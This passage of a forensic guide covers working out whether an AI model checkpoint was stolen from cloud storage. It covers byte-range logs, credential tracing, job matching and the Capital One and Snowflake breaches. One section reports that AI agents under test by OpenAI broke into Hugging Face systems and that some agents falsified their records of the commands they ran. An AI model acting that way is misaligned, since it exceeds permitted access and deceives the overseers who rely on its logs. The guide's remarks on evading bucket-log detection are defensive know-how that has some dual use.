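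The upper bound is the firmer result. If the logs are complete, this session downloaded at most 82.5 percent of the checkpoint. That gives the company little reassurance until the investigator has checked other sessions, other copies of the files and neighbouring checkpoints. For example, an intruder could take the missing shards from step 41,000, whose weights are nearly the same as those from step 40,000.

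### Server-side copies count as reads

Suppose the same session also copied shards 181 to 200 to an outside bucket. The copy would not require either the session's machine or the bucket's owner to download anything, and Azure's sample log entries for such copies record a response size of zero. The query above would therefore still give an upper bound of 825.5 GB, or 82.5 percent of the checkpoint. But whoever controls the outside bucket would also have all 100 GB of those shards, which the session never downloaded.

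The investigator should therefore record a successful copy as a full read of the object, whatever the byte field contains. For a copy made in parts, the investigator needs evidence that the parts covered the whole object or that the client completed the copy. Azure's 202 status doesn't show that the copy finished, so "probable full read" is the safer label until the investigator finds evidence that it did.

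An intruder who copies an object within the company's own buckets may download the copy later, so the investigator should also add the copy's key to the search and repeat the earlier steps.

### Interrupted downloads

When a transfer breaks off, the log may record the bytes sent before the failure. If a standard tool loses its connection after 5 MB of one piece, it normally requests that piece again from the beginning. The log then contains 598 requests for the shard instead of 597, and the bytes sent total 5 MB more than the shard's size. The extra response has an unusual size and comes just before a full response for the same key, which helps the investigator recognize the retry.

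A program may instead request the whole 5 GB shard at once. If the connection fails after 3 GB and the program resumes from there, the log has responses of 3 GB and 2 GB. These add up to the size of the shard, but if the log doesn't record byte ranges, the investigator can't be sure that the responses didn't overlap. If the program starts again from the beginning, the log has responses of 3 GB and 5 GB, which add up to 8 GB even though the second response contained the whole shard.

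Filtering by status code can remove interrupted reads. On Azure, an interrupted read may be logged with the status `Unknown` and the response type `NetworkError`, which Microsoft says most often means that the client closed the connection early. The byte count may also be empty. A reader could download most of a large object and then disconnect, so a search that keeps only codes 200 and 206 might miss nearly all of the data read. The investigator should keep these entries and mark any missing size as unknown.

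When a response is interrupted, the reader may receive slightly less of it than the server sent. This matters mainly if that response is the only evidence of a read.

### Grading the findings

The result is a grade for each object, session and version.

| Finding | Evidence | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full read | The ranges cover every byte, one response contained the whole object, or a server-side copy succeeded. If only the sizes fit a complete pass, the finding is "probable". | Shards 1–150 (probable) |
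| Partial read | The session received some of the contents, but the evidence doesn't support a full read. | Shards 151–180 |
| Listed only | The session listed the object or requested its metadata, but no entry shows that it received any contents. | Shards 181–200, if nobody copied them |
| No record | No entry connects the session with the object. | None |

Each finding should include the two bounds on how much was read and the logs that support them, because "partial read" alone could mean anything from one piece to nearly the whole shard. A refused read can go under "listed only" with a note that the session tried to read the object.

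The investigator grades the checkpoint as a whole by comparing the list of objects read with the checkpoint's index file. A session that read every weight shard listed in the index obtained the complete model, even if the optimizer files are graded "no record".

"No record" is the hardest grade to interpret, because the session may not have requested the object or the request may not have been logged. Reads that the company knows took place can help distinguish the two. If a training job loaded all 200 shards at 3 a.m. and its reads of shard 190 appear in the log, logging for that shard was working at about the time of the theft. If the job's reads are missing too, the lack of logged reads by the intruder is very weak evidence that the intruder didn't read the shard.

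## Tying a read to a person, job or intruder

Each row in the list of objects read belongs to a session, but few sessions belong to one person. In the running example, model servers load the checkpoint 10,000 times a day, while engineers and training jobs read it about 50 times. If all the training machines share the role `train-node`, a read of 200 shards by `train-node` could have come from any of them. To narrow it down, the investigator has to find out where the session's credentials came from, which job was running there, and whether that job needed the files.

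### Tracing an AWS session backwards

The CloudTrail event for shard 12 contains the role `train-node`, the session name `session-a` and the access key `ASIAEXAMPLE`. AWS issues such a key when a user or program calls AssumeRole, which exchanges the caller's existing credentials for temporary ones that belong to a role. CloudTrail records the call as a management event. The main fields would look roughly like this, with invented values:

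```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/job-launcher/i-0example17",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE2"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-08-14T01:58:40Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/train-node",
    "roleSessionName": "session-a"
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE" }
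  }
}
```

The record has two access keys, which are easy to confuse. The one in `userIdentity` is the key the caller already had, and the one in `responseElements` is the key AWS issued. The investigator therefore searches for the key from the read among the issued keys:

```sql
SELECT eventtime, sourceipaddress,
       useridentity.arn AS caller,
       useridentity.accesskeyid AS caller_key,
       useridentity.invokedby AS calling_service,
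       json_extract_scalar(requestparameters,
         '$.roleSessionName') AS session_name
FROM cloudtrail_management_events
WHERE account = '111122223333'
  AND region = 'us-east-1'
  AND timestamp BETWEEN '2026/08/13' AND '2026/08/14'
  AND eventname LIKE 'AssumeRole%'
  AND json_extract_scalar(responseelements,
        '$.credentials.accessKeyId') = 'ASIAEXAMPLE';
```

Netskope, a security company, describes the same kind of search and suggests that the call could have been made up to 36 hours before the read. The investigator usually doesn't have to guess, because the read's record includes the time the session began.

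In this example, the caller was also using a role, `job-launcher`. AWS calls this role chaining. The investigator repeats the search with `ASIAEXAMPLE2` and finds another AssumeRole record, from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 uses the machine's ID as the session name, so this chain ends at machine `i-0example17`.

| Where the chain ends | What the records identify | What remains unknown |
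|---|---|---|
| AWS user with a long-term key | The user name and the key | Who had the key |
| Company sign-in system | The employee's sign-in name | Who was using the account |
| Virtual machine | The machine's ID | Which job or process made the request |
| Kubernetes pod with a service account token | The namespace and service account | Which pod |
| Kubernetes pod with EKS Pod Identity | The namespace and the pod's name | Which process in the pod |
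| Another company's AWS account | The account number | Which user in that account |

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across a cluster, and a pod is the unit it places on a machine, usually one program and its helpers. EKS is AWS's version of Kubernetes. Hundreds of pods can use one service account, so the fourth row may leave almost as many pods that could have made the read as the role did.

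When a user from another account assumes a role, CloudTrail records the AssumeRole call in both the user's account and the account where the operation takes place, according to AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail*. The victim can trace the call to the outside account but needs that account's owner to identify the user.

The search can also fail because the records are somewhere else. In its 2026 guide to storage logging, AWS advises customers to leave management events out of the trail that records data events, so a company that followed the guide has to look for AssumeRole calls in a second trail. If that trail records only write events, it won't contain the calls, because CloudTrail classes AssumeRole as a read event. The call may also be logged in a different Region from the checkpoint read. If the trails lack the calls, the investigator can look in CloudTrail's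 event history, which keeps them for 90 days.

### What session names and source identity add

A session name can be enough to identify who made a read, with no further search. The blog post *Extract User Identity from AWS Cloudtrail* shows two samples. In one, a person signed in through AWS's single sign-on service, and the session name is that person's email address. In the other, an outside monitoring product used the name `AssumeRoleSession`, which doesn't identify anyone.

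The caller of AssumeRole normally chooses the session name, so an intruder can name a session after an engineer. The email address in the first sample is better evidence because the sign-in service set it. A company can also use a role's trust policy, which controls who may assume the role, to make AWS reject any session name other than the caller's user name.

Source identity is a label separate from the session name. Once set, it stays the same through a chain of roles, even though the session name can change with each new role. Red Canary, a security company, describes a user who passes through several roles before making an ordinary API call. The event for that call still contains the source identity from the first step, so the investigator can identify the user without following the keys from one record to the next.

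A trust policy can require a source identity, but AWS doesn't require one by default. Sessions that EC2 creates for a machine don't have one, and ordinary Kubernetes service account tokens don't supply one either. Sessions of these two kinds load most checkpoints, so source identity is more useful for tracing engineers than jobs. The table definition in AWS's guide also has no column for source identity, so an investigator who uses that definition has to add one before concluding that the field was empty.

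A reliable user name identifies only an account, which somebody other than its owner may have been using. AWS explains that when a user signs in with a second factor and then assumes a role, CloudTrail marks the role's actions with `mfaAuthenticated: true`. This mark makes it less likely that someone signed in with a stolen password, but an intruder who stole the session's credentials after sign-in would produce the same mark. To connect the account to a person, the investigator needs the sign-in records, the laptop's address and, often, an interview.

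### Impersonation on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, a user or program can impersonate a service account by requesting a short-lived token for it. The audit entry for a read then has the service account in its usual place and the original caller in a second field:

```json
"authenticationInfo": {
  "principalEmail": "train-node@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com",
  "serviceAccountDelegationInfo": [
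    { "firstPartyPrincipal": { "principalEmail": "engineer@example.com" } }
  ]
}
```

This is simpler than on AWS because Google's log entry for the read contains the link, which an AWS investigator has to find in an earlier record. Google also logs the request for the token, under the method name `GenerateAccessToken`, but only if the customer has turned on Data Access logs for the identity service.

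The second field is missing when nobody impersonated the account. When a program reads a checkpoint with a token from its virtual machine, the audit entry contains only the service account attached to that machine. The investigator then has to trace the read using the IP address, the user agent or a custom audit header with the job's number. If someone used a downloaded key file, the entry identifies the key, and the Admin Activity log should show who created it.

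### Which job was on the machine

Suppose the trace ends at machine `i-0example17`, whose address is 10.0.4.17 and whose name on the cluster is `gpu-017`. On a cluster that runs Slurm, the accounting database can show which jobs were using it at 02:11:

```
TZ=UTC sacct --allusers --allocations --duplicates --nodelist=gpu-017
  --starttime=2026-08-14T02:10:00 --endtime=2026-08-14T02:13:00
  --format=JobID,User,JobName,Start,End,State

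JobID   User     JobName        Start                End                  State
48213   eng1017  run-7-restart  2026-08-14T02:05:12  2026-08-15T09:40:03  COMPLETED
```

Slurm normally reports local time, while the cloud logs use UTC. Without the `TZ` setting, an investigator on a cluster in California might look up 2:11 a.m. local time, seven hours after the read. A job that Slurm restarts keeps its number, and the command shows only the latest run unless the `--duplicates` option is set. Training jobs restart often, and each restart loads a checkpoint.

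If the name `run-7-restart` is accurate, the job had a reason to read a checkpoint from run 7. A job from run 9 that was on the same machine at the time of the read would need some other reason to read that checkpoint. If an administrator has turned the feature on, Slurm also stores the job scripts that users submit, which may contain the command that read the files.

A match shows that the machine was assigned to the job, but it doesn't prove that the job made the request. Some clusters let several jobs share a machine, and an administrator can log in directly without appearing in Slurm's accounting. Only process records from the machine can distinguish these cases.

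Kubernetes keeps much less history. By default, it stores pod placement events for one hour, and a pod's entry disappears when somebody deletes the pod. The lasting record is the audit log of the cluster's API server, which can show which machine the scheduler assigned a pod to. EKS customers have to turn that log on. A pod often has its own IP address, but another pod may receive the same address minutes later, so the investigator needs both the address and the time to identify the pod.

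The investigator can match a large number of reads to machines and jobs in one query. This requires the source address in the `object_reads` table, a second table that lists each machine's address, and a third that lists the machines each job used.

```sql
SELECT r.principal, r.session_id, r.source_ip,
       MIN(r.start_time) AS first_read,
       SUM(r.bytes_sent) AS bytes_sent
FROM object_reads r
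LEFT JOIN node_addresses n
  ON n.ip = r.source_ip
 AND r.start_time >= n.valid_from
 AND r.start_time < n.valid_to
LEFT JOIN jobs j
  ON j.node = n.node
 AND r.start_time >= j.start_time - INTERVAL '2' MINUTE
 AND r.start_time <= j.end_time + INTERVAL '2' MINUTE
WHERE j.job_id IS NULL
GROUP BY 1, 2, 3;
```

The result contains only reads without a matching job. The two-minute margin allows for clocks that disagree, but it also accepts a read made just after a job ended. Jobs that are still running need a temporary end time, or all their reads will appear as unmatched. If the machines reach the bucket through a shared gateway, they all have the same address in the log, and the investigator has to match on the machine ID in the session name instead.

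### Separating an illicit read from routine loads

Reads with no matching job are a good place to start, but some will be legitimate, such as those from an engineer testing a download on a spare machine. The other clues come from comparing a read with the thousands of ordinary reads around it.

**Network origin.** AWS issues a temporary key to one caller, so in most clusters a key used from two machines is worth investigating. This check can reveal stolen role credentials, like those in the Capital One breach, even when the role is familiar. AWS's guide has a query that lists every address with more than 100 requests a day and counts the identities behind it. That threshold is far too low for checkpoints because a single shard takes 597 requests. Counting the addresses behind each key would be more useful. The count should include only reads, because in a normal job the same machine may request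 its credentials through a gateway with a public address and read the bucket through a private connection, which gives the AssumeRole record and the read different addresses.

**Client program.** Machines built from the same image usually send the same user agent, including the version number. An upgrade can change the version on 400 machines in one morning, so a new version on only one machine is more worth investigating.

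Elastic publishes a detection rule for Azure that alerts the first time AzCopy uses a shared access signature (SAS) to read an object from a storage account. If a company already uses AzCopy with a SAS, the rule would not alert on a theft that did the same. The rule also requires status 200, so it could catch the download of a small configuration file and miss every shard that AzCopy fetched in ranges. Elastic lists migrations, backups and routine scripts as likely causes of false alarms but gives no error rate.

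The order of requests can help distinguish a model server from somebody copying a folder. A model server often reads the index file first to get the shard names, then requests only the files it needs. A recursive copy with the AWS command-line tool lists the prefix, then requests the keys in alphabetical order. A listing followed by `config.json`, every `model-` file and every `optimizer-` file therefore looks like a folder copy. Parallel downloads mix up the requests, so the investigator should compare the first request for each shard. This is a weak clue unless the company's own loads follow a steady pattern, and a thief who runs the company's loading script will produce the same pattern.

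A model server doesn't need the optimizer files, so it is unusual for one to read them. The innocent explanation is a careless startup script that copies the whole checkpoint folder, in which case every server with that script will have read them too. A session that didn't read the optimizer files could still be a theft, since a thief may not want them either.

The investigator can also compare the amount a server read with the number of times the program started on it. If each server normally runs eight processes that each load the whole 1 TB checkpoint, one start produces 8 TB of reads. If the program started once but the server read 9 TB, the investigator needs to explain the extra copy. The program may have retried a failed load, in which case the server's own log should show the failure.

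The error rate of any such test matters because there are so many routine loads. At a company with 10,000 loads a day, a rule that wrongly flags one in a thousand produces 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. A single theft that year would be one alert among 3,651. Requiring two clues, each with that error rate, would reduce the false alarms to about four a year if the clues were independent. They often aren't, because a new machine image can change the client program and the order of requests on the same day. A team can measure its false alarms by running the rule over last month's logs, and can estimate how many thefts it would miss by staging a few downloads.

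### When the intruder uses the job's own credentials

All these clues become weaker as the intruder's access looks more like a real job's. An intruder on `gpu-017` at 02:11 can use the job's credentials, address and client program, and the scheduler will show a job with a good reason to read run 7. The extra load is then the main remaining sign in the storage log. The machine may have better evidence, such as a process that doesn't belong to the job or a large transfer to an outside address.

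If the intruder waits for the job to download the shards and then copies them from the machine's disk, there isn't even an extra load, and no query on the bucket's log can find the theft.

If an engineer with permission to read the checkpoint downloads it to a work machine, investigators may trace the read to that engineer in minutes. But finding out whether the download was part of the job means asking the engineer's manager and checking task records, along with any evidence of what happened to the files afterwards.

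### Assigning actions to AI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face. An agent here is a model with tools that let it execute commands. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), many of its test workloads had used the same credential for an internal package server. As with a shared role, the credential alone could not distinguish one agent from another.

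Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real effects from decoys. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the events came from some of the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine they had used. Hugging Face matched about 17,600 actions in those logs with its platform logs and concluded that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, with no customer models affected. It could have missed any access that was absent from the recovered logs or its platform records.

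OpenAI's report lists by name or size some of the data taken, including four private code repositories, a 16 MB archive, a 731 MB file and ten rows of an evaluation dataset. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their separate investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

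Working for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined which agents did what. The extent of the compromise was outside the scope of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could assign a message to an agent by finding the transcript with the action that wrote it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

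They also tested whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. A company can test its checkpoint logs the same way, by picking 100 loads at random from the scheduler's records and counting how many appear in the bucket's log.

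Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They had also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and one of these missed a large amount of data before anyone noticed. Investigators who use a job's own log to explain a read of a checkpoint also risk relying on a falsified record, because an intruder who controls the job may be able to edit that log. The bucket's log is harder for the intruder to reach, so the two logs should agree on which files the job read and when.

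## Capital One, 2019: what the logs established

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, got through a misconfigured firewall at the US bank Capital One, obtained the credentials of one of its roles, and copied data on about 106 million people who held or had applied for its credit cards. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that she downloaded nearly 30 GB, about the size of six shards of the example checkpoint.

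*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019) describes the investigation in detail. Joel Martini, an FBI agent, signed it 12 days after Capital One first heard of the leak. Much of it reports what the bank told the FBI about its logs, but it does not reproduce any log entries.

### From the tip to the logs

At 1:25 a.m. on 17 July 2019, a stranger emailed the address that Capital One keeps for security reports. The writer said that some of the bank's S3 data seemed to have leaked in a file on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave a link. The file had a timestamp of 21 April. It contained the IP address of a server, a list of more than 700 folders or buckets, and code for three commands:

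1. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in `WAF-Role`. (WAF usually stands for web application firewall.)
2. The second used the role to list the bank's buckets.
3. The third, a sync command, used the role to copy data from the buckets it had permission to read.

Capital One ran the commands, confirmed that they worked, and confirmed that the names in the list matched its buckets. Running an intruder's commands creates new log entries under the same role, so investigators should record when they run them.

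The bank's logs recorded the listing command on 21 April, and the timestamp matched the one on the GitHub file, which linked the tip to the logs. Capital One then searched for other requests that had come through the firewall in the same unusual way. It found some from IP addresses beginning with 46.246 and others from exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Martini traced the 46.246 addresses to IPredator, a company that sells a virtual private network (VPN) with servers in Sweden.

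| Date in 2019 | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | An IPredator address tried to reach the bank's data | Capital One's logs |
| 22 March | The role listed the buckets several times, apparently through Tor | Capital One's logs; Martini identified Tor |
| 22 March | The role ran the sync command a number of times, partly from an IPredator address | Capital One's logs |
| 22 March | The role copied a file whose name ended in `snappy.parquet` | Capital One's logs |
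| 21 April | Somebody listed the buckets from an IPredator address | Capital One's logs, matched with the file in the tip |
| 26 June | A user called "erratic" claimed to have files labelled with the role's name | Messages on Slack, a workplace chat service |
| 29 July | Thompson's storage devices held a copy of the data | Seized devices |

The dates don't fully agree. Martini mentions copying on 22 March only, while Capital One dates the theft to 22 and 23 March. A download that ran past midnight or a conversion from local time to UTC would explain the difference. Martini also refers to malicious activity on 19 April, a date missing from his list of log findings, so he may have left out some entries or made a mistake.

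Capital One doesn't count 21 April among the dates of the theft, although the file from that day contained the sync command. The company evidently concluded that the intruder had listed the buckets that day without taking more data. Neither its statement nor the complaint explains how it knew.

### How the FBI found a name

The logs led to a role and a VPN company. Thompson's name came from the tip, because the GitHub file's address included her full name. Martini then found a list of servers posted in the same GitHub account, and all their IP addresses began with 46.246.

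Martini connected the theft to a list she had posted on Slack as "erratic", because the sync command would have saved the stolen files in a folder with the role's name. On 4 July she also asked for information about the `snappy.parquet` file, one of the files the role had copied in March.

FBI agents searched Thompson's home on 29 July. According to *U.S. jury indicts suspected Capital One hacker on wire fraud, data theft* (2019), the devices they seized contained a copy of the data, and investigators found no evidence that she had sold or shared it. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that she was convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions and that, after an appeals court vacated her 2022 sentence, the trial judge again sentenced her to time served, with five years of supervised release, including three of home confinement.

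### Did Capital One log individual reads?

The complaint, Capital One's public statement and the regulator's order against the bank do not answer this question. None of them mentions CloudTrail data events or S3 server access logs. Trial exhibits or filings in the customers' lawsuit might answer it.

The bucket listings don't help, because ListBuckets is a management event in CloudTrail. The sync commands are more suggestive. A sync is a series of listings and reads, so no S3 log would contain an entry called "sync". Capital One must have inferred the command from other entries, but Martini doesn't describe them.

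The complaint states that 22 March was the only time the role accessed the `snappy.parquet` file between 1 January and 20 July 2019, which is the closest thing to a record of a read. To know this, Capital One needed records linking the role to that file over more than six months. Data events or access logs would have provided them. If the bucket used KMS encryption, Decrypt records could have too, because AWS had not yet introduced Bucket Keys. The statement therefore doesn't show which kind of logging the bank had.

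It also covers only one file. The complaint doesn't say how many files the role copied or how many bytes of each it received.

The *Consent Order* (2020) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, is about different failures. The OCC found that Capital One had moved to the cloud without adequate risk assessment, network security or protection against data loss, and without "effective dispositioning of alerts", meaning decisions about what to do with each alert. Capital One paid $80 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order doesn't connect the finding about alerts with any particular event, so it doesn't establish that staff overlooked a warning about Thompson.

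According to CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies allegedly breached*, AWS blamed the firewall's configuration in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden on 13 August 2019, and said that permissions set by Capital One had made matters worse because they were "likely broader than intended". Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AWS. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, sets out their argument that AWS should have protected its customers from server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests on the attacker's behalf. This dispute was about who should have prevented the theft, so it doesn't settle what the bank had logged.

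### From stolen files to affected people

Even a perfect log of reads would have given Capital One only a list of files. To count the people affected, the bank had to open those files, find the personal data in them, and work out which records belonged to the same person. Someone who applied for a card in 2006 and again in 2015, for example, may have two records with different addresses.

Most of the data in the files came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019. The files also contained customers' credit scores, balances and payment histories, and fragments of transaction data from 23 days in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The bank had encrypted some Social Security numbers or replaced them with stand-in values, a technique known as tokenization. It says that less than 1 percent of Social Security numbers were compromised.

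The count changed as the analysis continued:

| Source | Social Security numbers | Bank account numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint, July 2019 | About 120,000 | About 77,000 |
| Capital One's statement on the breach | About 140,000 | About 80,000 |
| Capital One's update, February 2021 | About 4,700 more | No change announced |

Capital One found the additional people on 27 January 2021, 18 months after it discovered the breach. It attributed the revision to its "ongoing analysis of the files stolen", so the new number apparently came from looking more closely at files it already knew about, not from newly discovered reads. In April 2021, Capital One reported that the same analysis had found more affected customers and applicants in Canada, though too few to change the total it had announced.

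The bank hasn't explained why it missed these people the first time. Their Social Security numbers may have been in unexpected places. For example, a search of the column meant for these numbers would miss one that an applicant had typed into an address field. If the bank had tokenized most of the numbers in the expected column, the exposed ones may have been mainly in places like this, which are the hardest to search.

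In a filing among the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, Capital One reported 4,678 additional customers, which brought the total to 198,419. The earlier total was therefore 193,741, more than the 140,000 Social Security numbers in the bank's public statement. The larger figure may include customers who had only a bank account number exposed. The 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers add up to 220,000, so the totals would fit if roughly 26,000 customers had both exposed. Capital One doesn't confirm this, and the rounded figures allow only a rough check.

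### Applying the case to a checkpoint

Thompson's requests used valid credentials for a role that had permission to read the data, so S3 treated them as authorized. A search for refused requests would have missed the successful copying. An investigator looking for a stolen checkpoint would have the same problem with `train-node`.

The most useful warning sign was the bucket listing. According to Capital One, the firewall's role didn't normally list buckets. A training job usually has its bucket's name in its settings, so it has little reason to list every bucket in the account. A team could set an alert for any training role that makes this request, without paying for data events. A similar alert at Capital One could have gone off on 22 March, 117 days before the tip. The alert wouldn't catch an intruder who already knew the bucket's name, perhaps from a script on the training machine.

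Capital One had the March log entries all that time, but its account of the discovery begins with the tip. It was fortunate to have kept those entries. On 17 July the listing of 21 April was 87 days old, just inside the 90 days that CloudTrail's event history covers. A company that relied on the event history could have found that listing but not the March entries, and might have concluded that the intruder had only listed its buckets.

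Other victims may have learned of the theft from the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker indicted* (2019) describes intrusions at more than 30 other entities and says law enforcement was still working to notify the victims it had identified.

If a company has no record of reads, an intruder with only one role could have taken at most what that role had permission to read. If the role could read only `run-7/`, the possible loss is limited to that run, but if it could read every bucket, the company has to assume that every checkpoint was taken. The investigator needs the permissions as they were on the day of the theft, which the management events may show.

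The FBI also recovered a copy of the stolen data, which gave Capital One a way to check its logs that most victims lack. Investigators could compare the files on the seized devices with the files recorded in the logs. A file that appeared on a device but not in the logs would reveal a gap in the logging. Capital One says the government believes it recovered the data, but the bank doesn't describe making such a comparison.

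A recovered copy of a checkpoint would be even more useful, because a matching hash would prove that the thief had the whole shard, which the sizes in an S3 log often can't prove. But someone who steals weights for a foreign government or a competitor is unlikely to leave the copy where the police can seize it. A shard's absence from a seized device would also be weak evidence that the thief never had it, since the thief could have moved or deleted it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* alleges that Thompson copied the data to her own server, and in June she wrote on Slack that she was archiving it because she wanted it off the server.

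The slowest part of Capital One's work was searching and matching the customer records in the files, which took 18 months. Weight files have no such records, so investigators can instead compare the shards read with the checkpoint's index. The amount taken also matters differently, because a model wouldn't run with only half its shards, while half of Capital One's files would still have exposed millions of people.

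Finding the reads would probably be harder in the running example, because one extra load wouldn't stand out among 10,000 a day. At Capital One, the firewall's role accessed the `snappy.parquet` file only once in more than six months, so that access stood out as soon as somebody looked.

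## The Snowflake customer breaches of 2024: what query records established

Snowflake, the cloud database service, keeps a history of every customer's logins and queries by default. The records in the 2024 breaches of its customers are therefore less in doubt than those in the Capital One case, because Capital One hasn't explained which logs it used to trace the theft from its buckets.

From April 2024, a group the security firm Mandiant calls UNC5537 used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' accounts, copied their data and tried to extort many of the customers. By 10 June, about 165 organizations had been warned that their data might be exposed, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). The passwords came mainly from malware that collects saved logins, and some dated back to November 2020, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The compromised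 customers hadn't turned on multifactor authentication, according to TechTarget.

Mandiant (2024) traced every incident it handled to compromised customer credentials and found no evidence of a break-in at Snowflake. Snowflake therefore treated the intruders' queries as authorized, just as S3 had treated the requests in the Capital One theft.

### What Snowflake records by default

Customers search these records with SQL, through what Snowflake calls views. The three most useful ones each cover the past 365 days.

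| View | What it records | Maximum usual delay | Edition required |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LOGIN_HISTORY` | Each login attempt, with the user, IP address and sign-in methods | 2 hours | Any |
| `QUERY_HISTORY` | The text of each SQL statement, with the user, session and numbers of rows | 45 minutes | Any |
| `ACCESS_HISTORY` | The tables and columns that each query read or wrote | 3 hours | Enterprise or higher |

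Snowflake's *Account Usage* specifies which edition, or paid service level, `ACCESS_HISTORY` requires. A customer on a lower edition can still find most table names in the query text, but doesn't get the list of columns, which matters when a query uses an asterisk to request all of them. The customer also doesn't get the names of the underlying tables when a query reads them through a saved view.

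Snowflake has both a view and a function named `QUERY_HISTORY`, which can mislead an investigator. The function covers only the past seven days, according to Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view*. A customer who received a warning on 10 June and searched with the function would have found nothing from April, although the view still had the records.

The histories also have gaps. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* lists several, including failed queries and uses of `RESULT_SCAN`, a command that retrieves the results of an earlier query. An intruder logged in as an employee might use it to collect the results of the employee's recent queries. The command should still appear in `QUERY_HISTORY`, but the investigator would have to find the earlier query to learn what data the intruder retrieved.

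Shared data leaves a bigger gap in the query records. When a Snowflake customer lets another company's account query its tables, Snowflake logs those queries only in the other company's account. If an intruder breaks into that account, the owner of the data has no record of what the intruder read. CloudTrail is better in this respect because it can send an event to both the requester and the bucket's owner.

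### One theft, statement by statement

CyberMaterial's *UNC5537* (2024) summarizes the commands that Mandiant saw the group repeat in many customers' accounts. Suppose an intruder has the password of a user called `analyst7` and wants a table of 40 million customers. After a login at 02:11, the query history might contain these statements, with invented values:

```
02:14:05  SHOW TABLES;
02:16:40  SELECT * FROM sales.public.customers LIMIT 10;
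02:19:12  CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE tmp_a;
02:19:55  COPY INTO @tmp_a FROM sales.public.customers
            FILE_FORMAT = (TYPE = CSV COMPRESSION = GZIP);
02:31:20  GET @tmp_a file:///C:/out/;
```

The login record proves that somebody with the password got in, but not that they read any data. According to Snowflake's *LOGIN_HISTORY view*, the record includes the method used for each authentication factor, and the second-factor field is empty if the user needed only a password. The group mostly connected through two commercial VPN services, so the IP address would rarely identify a person. Investigators can still use it to find the intruder's queries, because one ID links each login to a session and another links each session to its queries. The query below follows these links and is based on a sample from Snowflake and one of Mandiant's methods for finding the client program.

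```sql
SELECT stmt.start_time, logins.client_ip, stmt.user_name,
       JSON_EXTRACT_PATH_TEXT(sess.client_environment,
         'APPLICATION') AS program,
       stmt.query_type, stmt.rows_written_to_result,
       stmt.rows_unloaded, stmt.query_text
FROM snowflake.account_usage.query_history AS stmt
JOIN snowflake.account_usage.sessions AS sess
  ON stmt.session_id = sess.session_id
JOIN snowflake.account_usage.login_history AS logins
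  ON sess.login_event_id = logins.event_id
WHERE logins.client_ip = '198.51.100.8'
  AND stmt.start_time >= '2024-04-14'
ORDER BY stmt.start_time;
```

`SHOW TABLES` gave the intruders the names of the tables but not their contents, much like a bucket listing. Mandiant also saw many `SHOW GRANT` queries before thefts. The intruders used them to check that the user they controlled had access to a table before selecting data from it.

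The `SELECT` statement returned only ten rows, and the query history records that number. Without the limit, the attackers could have stolen the table with that statement alone. CyberMaterial reports that the group downloaded some tables this way, in which case the history would show the size of the result in rows and bytes.

A stage is a storage area for files going into or out of Snowflake's tables. An intruder's creation of a stage doesn't show that they took anything. Snowflake deletes a temporary stage when the session ends, so an investigator can't inspect its files afterwards. Mandiant notes that records of the stage's creation and deletion remain.

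The `COPY INTO` statement is the strongest evidence of what the intruder selected. It names the table and has no filter. The query history would show that 40 million rows were unloaded, and `ACCESS_HISTORY` would show which columns. Together, these records prove that somebody wrote the entire table to files in the stage, but the files were still inside Snowflake at that point. The byte count is hard to compare with the table's size because the intruder compressed the files.

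`GET` downloads files from a stage to the user's machine, but its record doesn't prove that the download finished. According to Snowflake, a status of `success` for this command means only that the transfer was authorized. Network values such as the number of bytes sent can't confirm the download either, because Mandiant found, after discussing them with Snowflake, that they were "not entirely accurate". Mandiant advised investigators not to use these values when reporting how much data a client lost.

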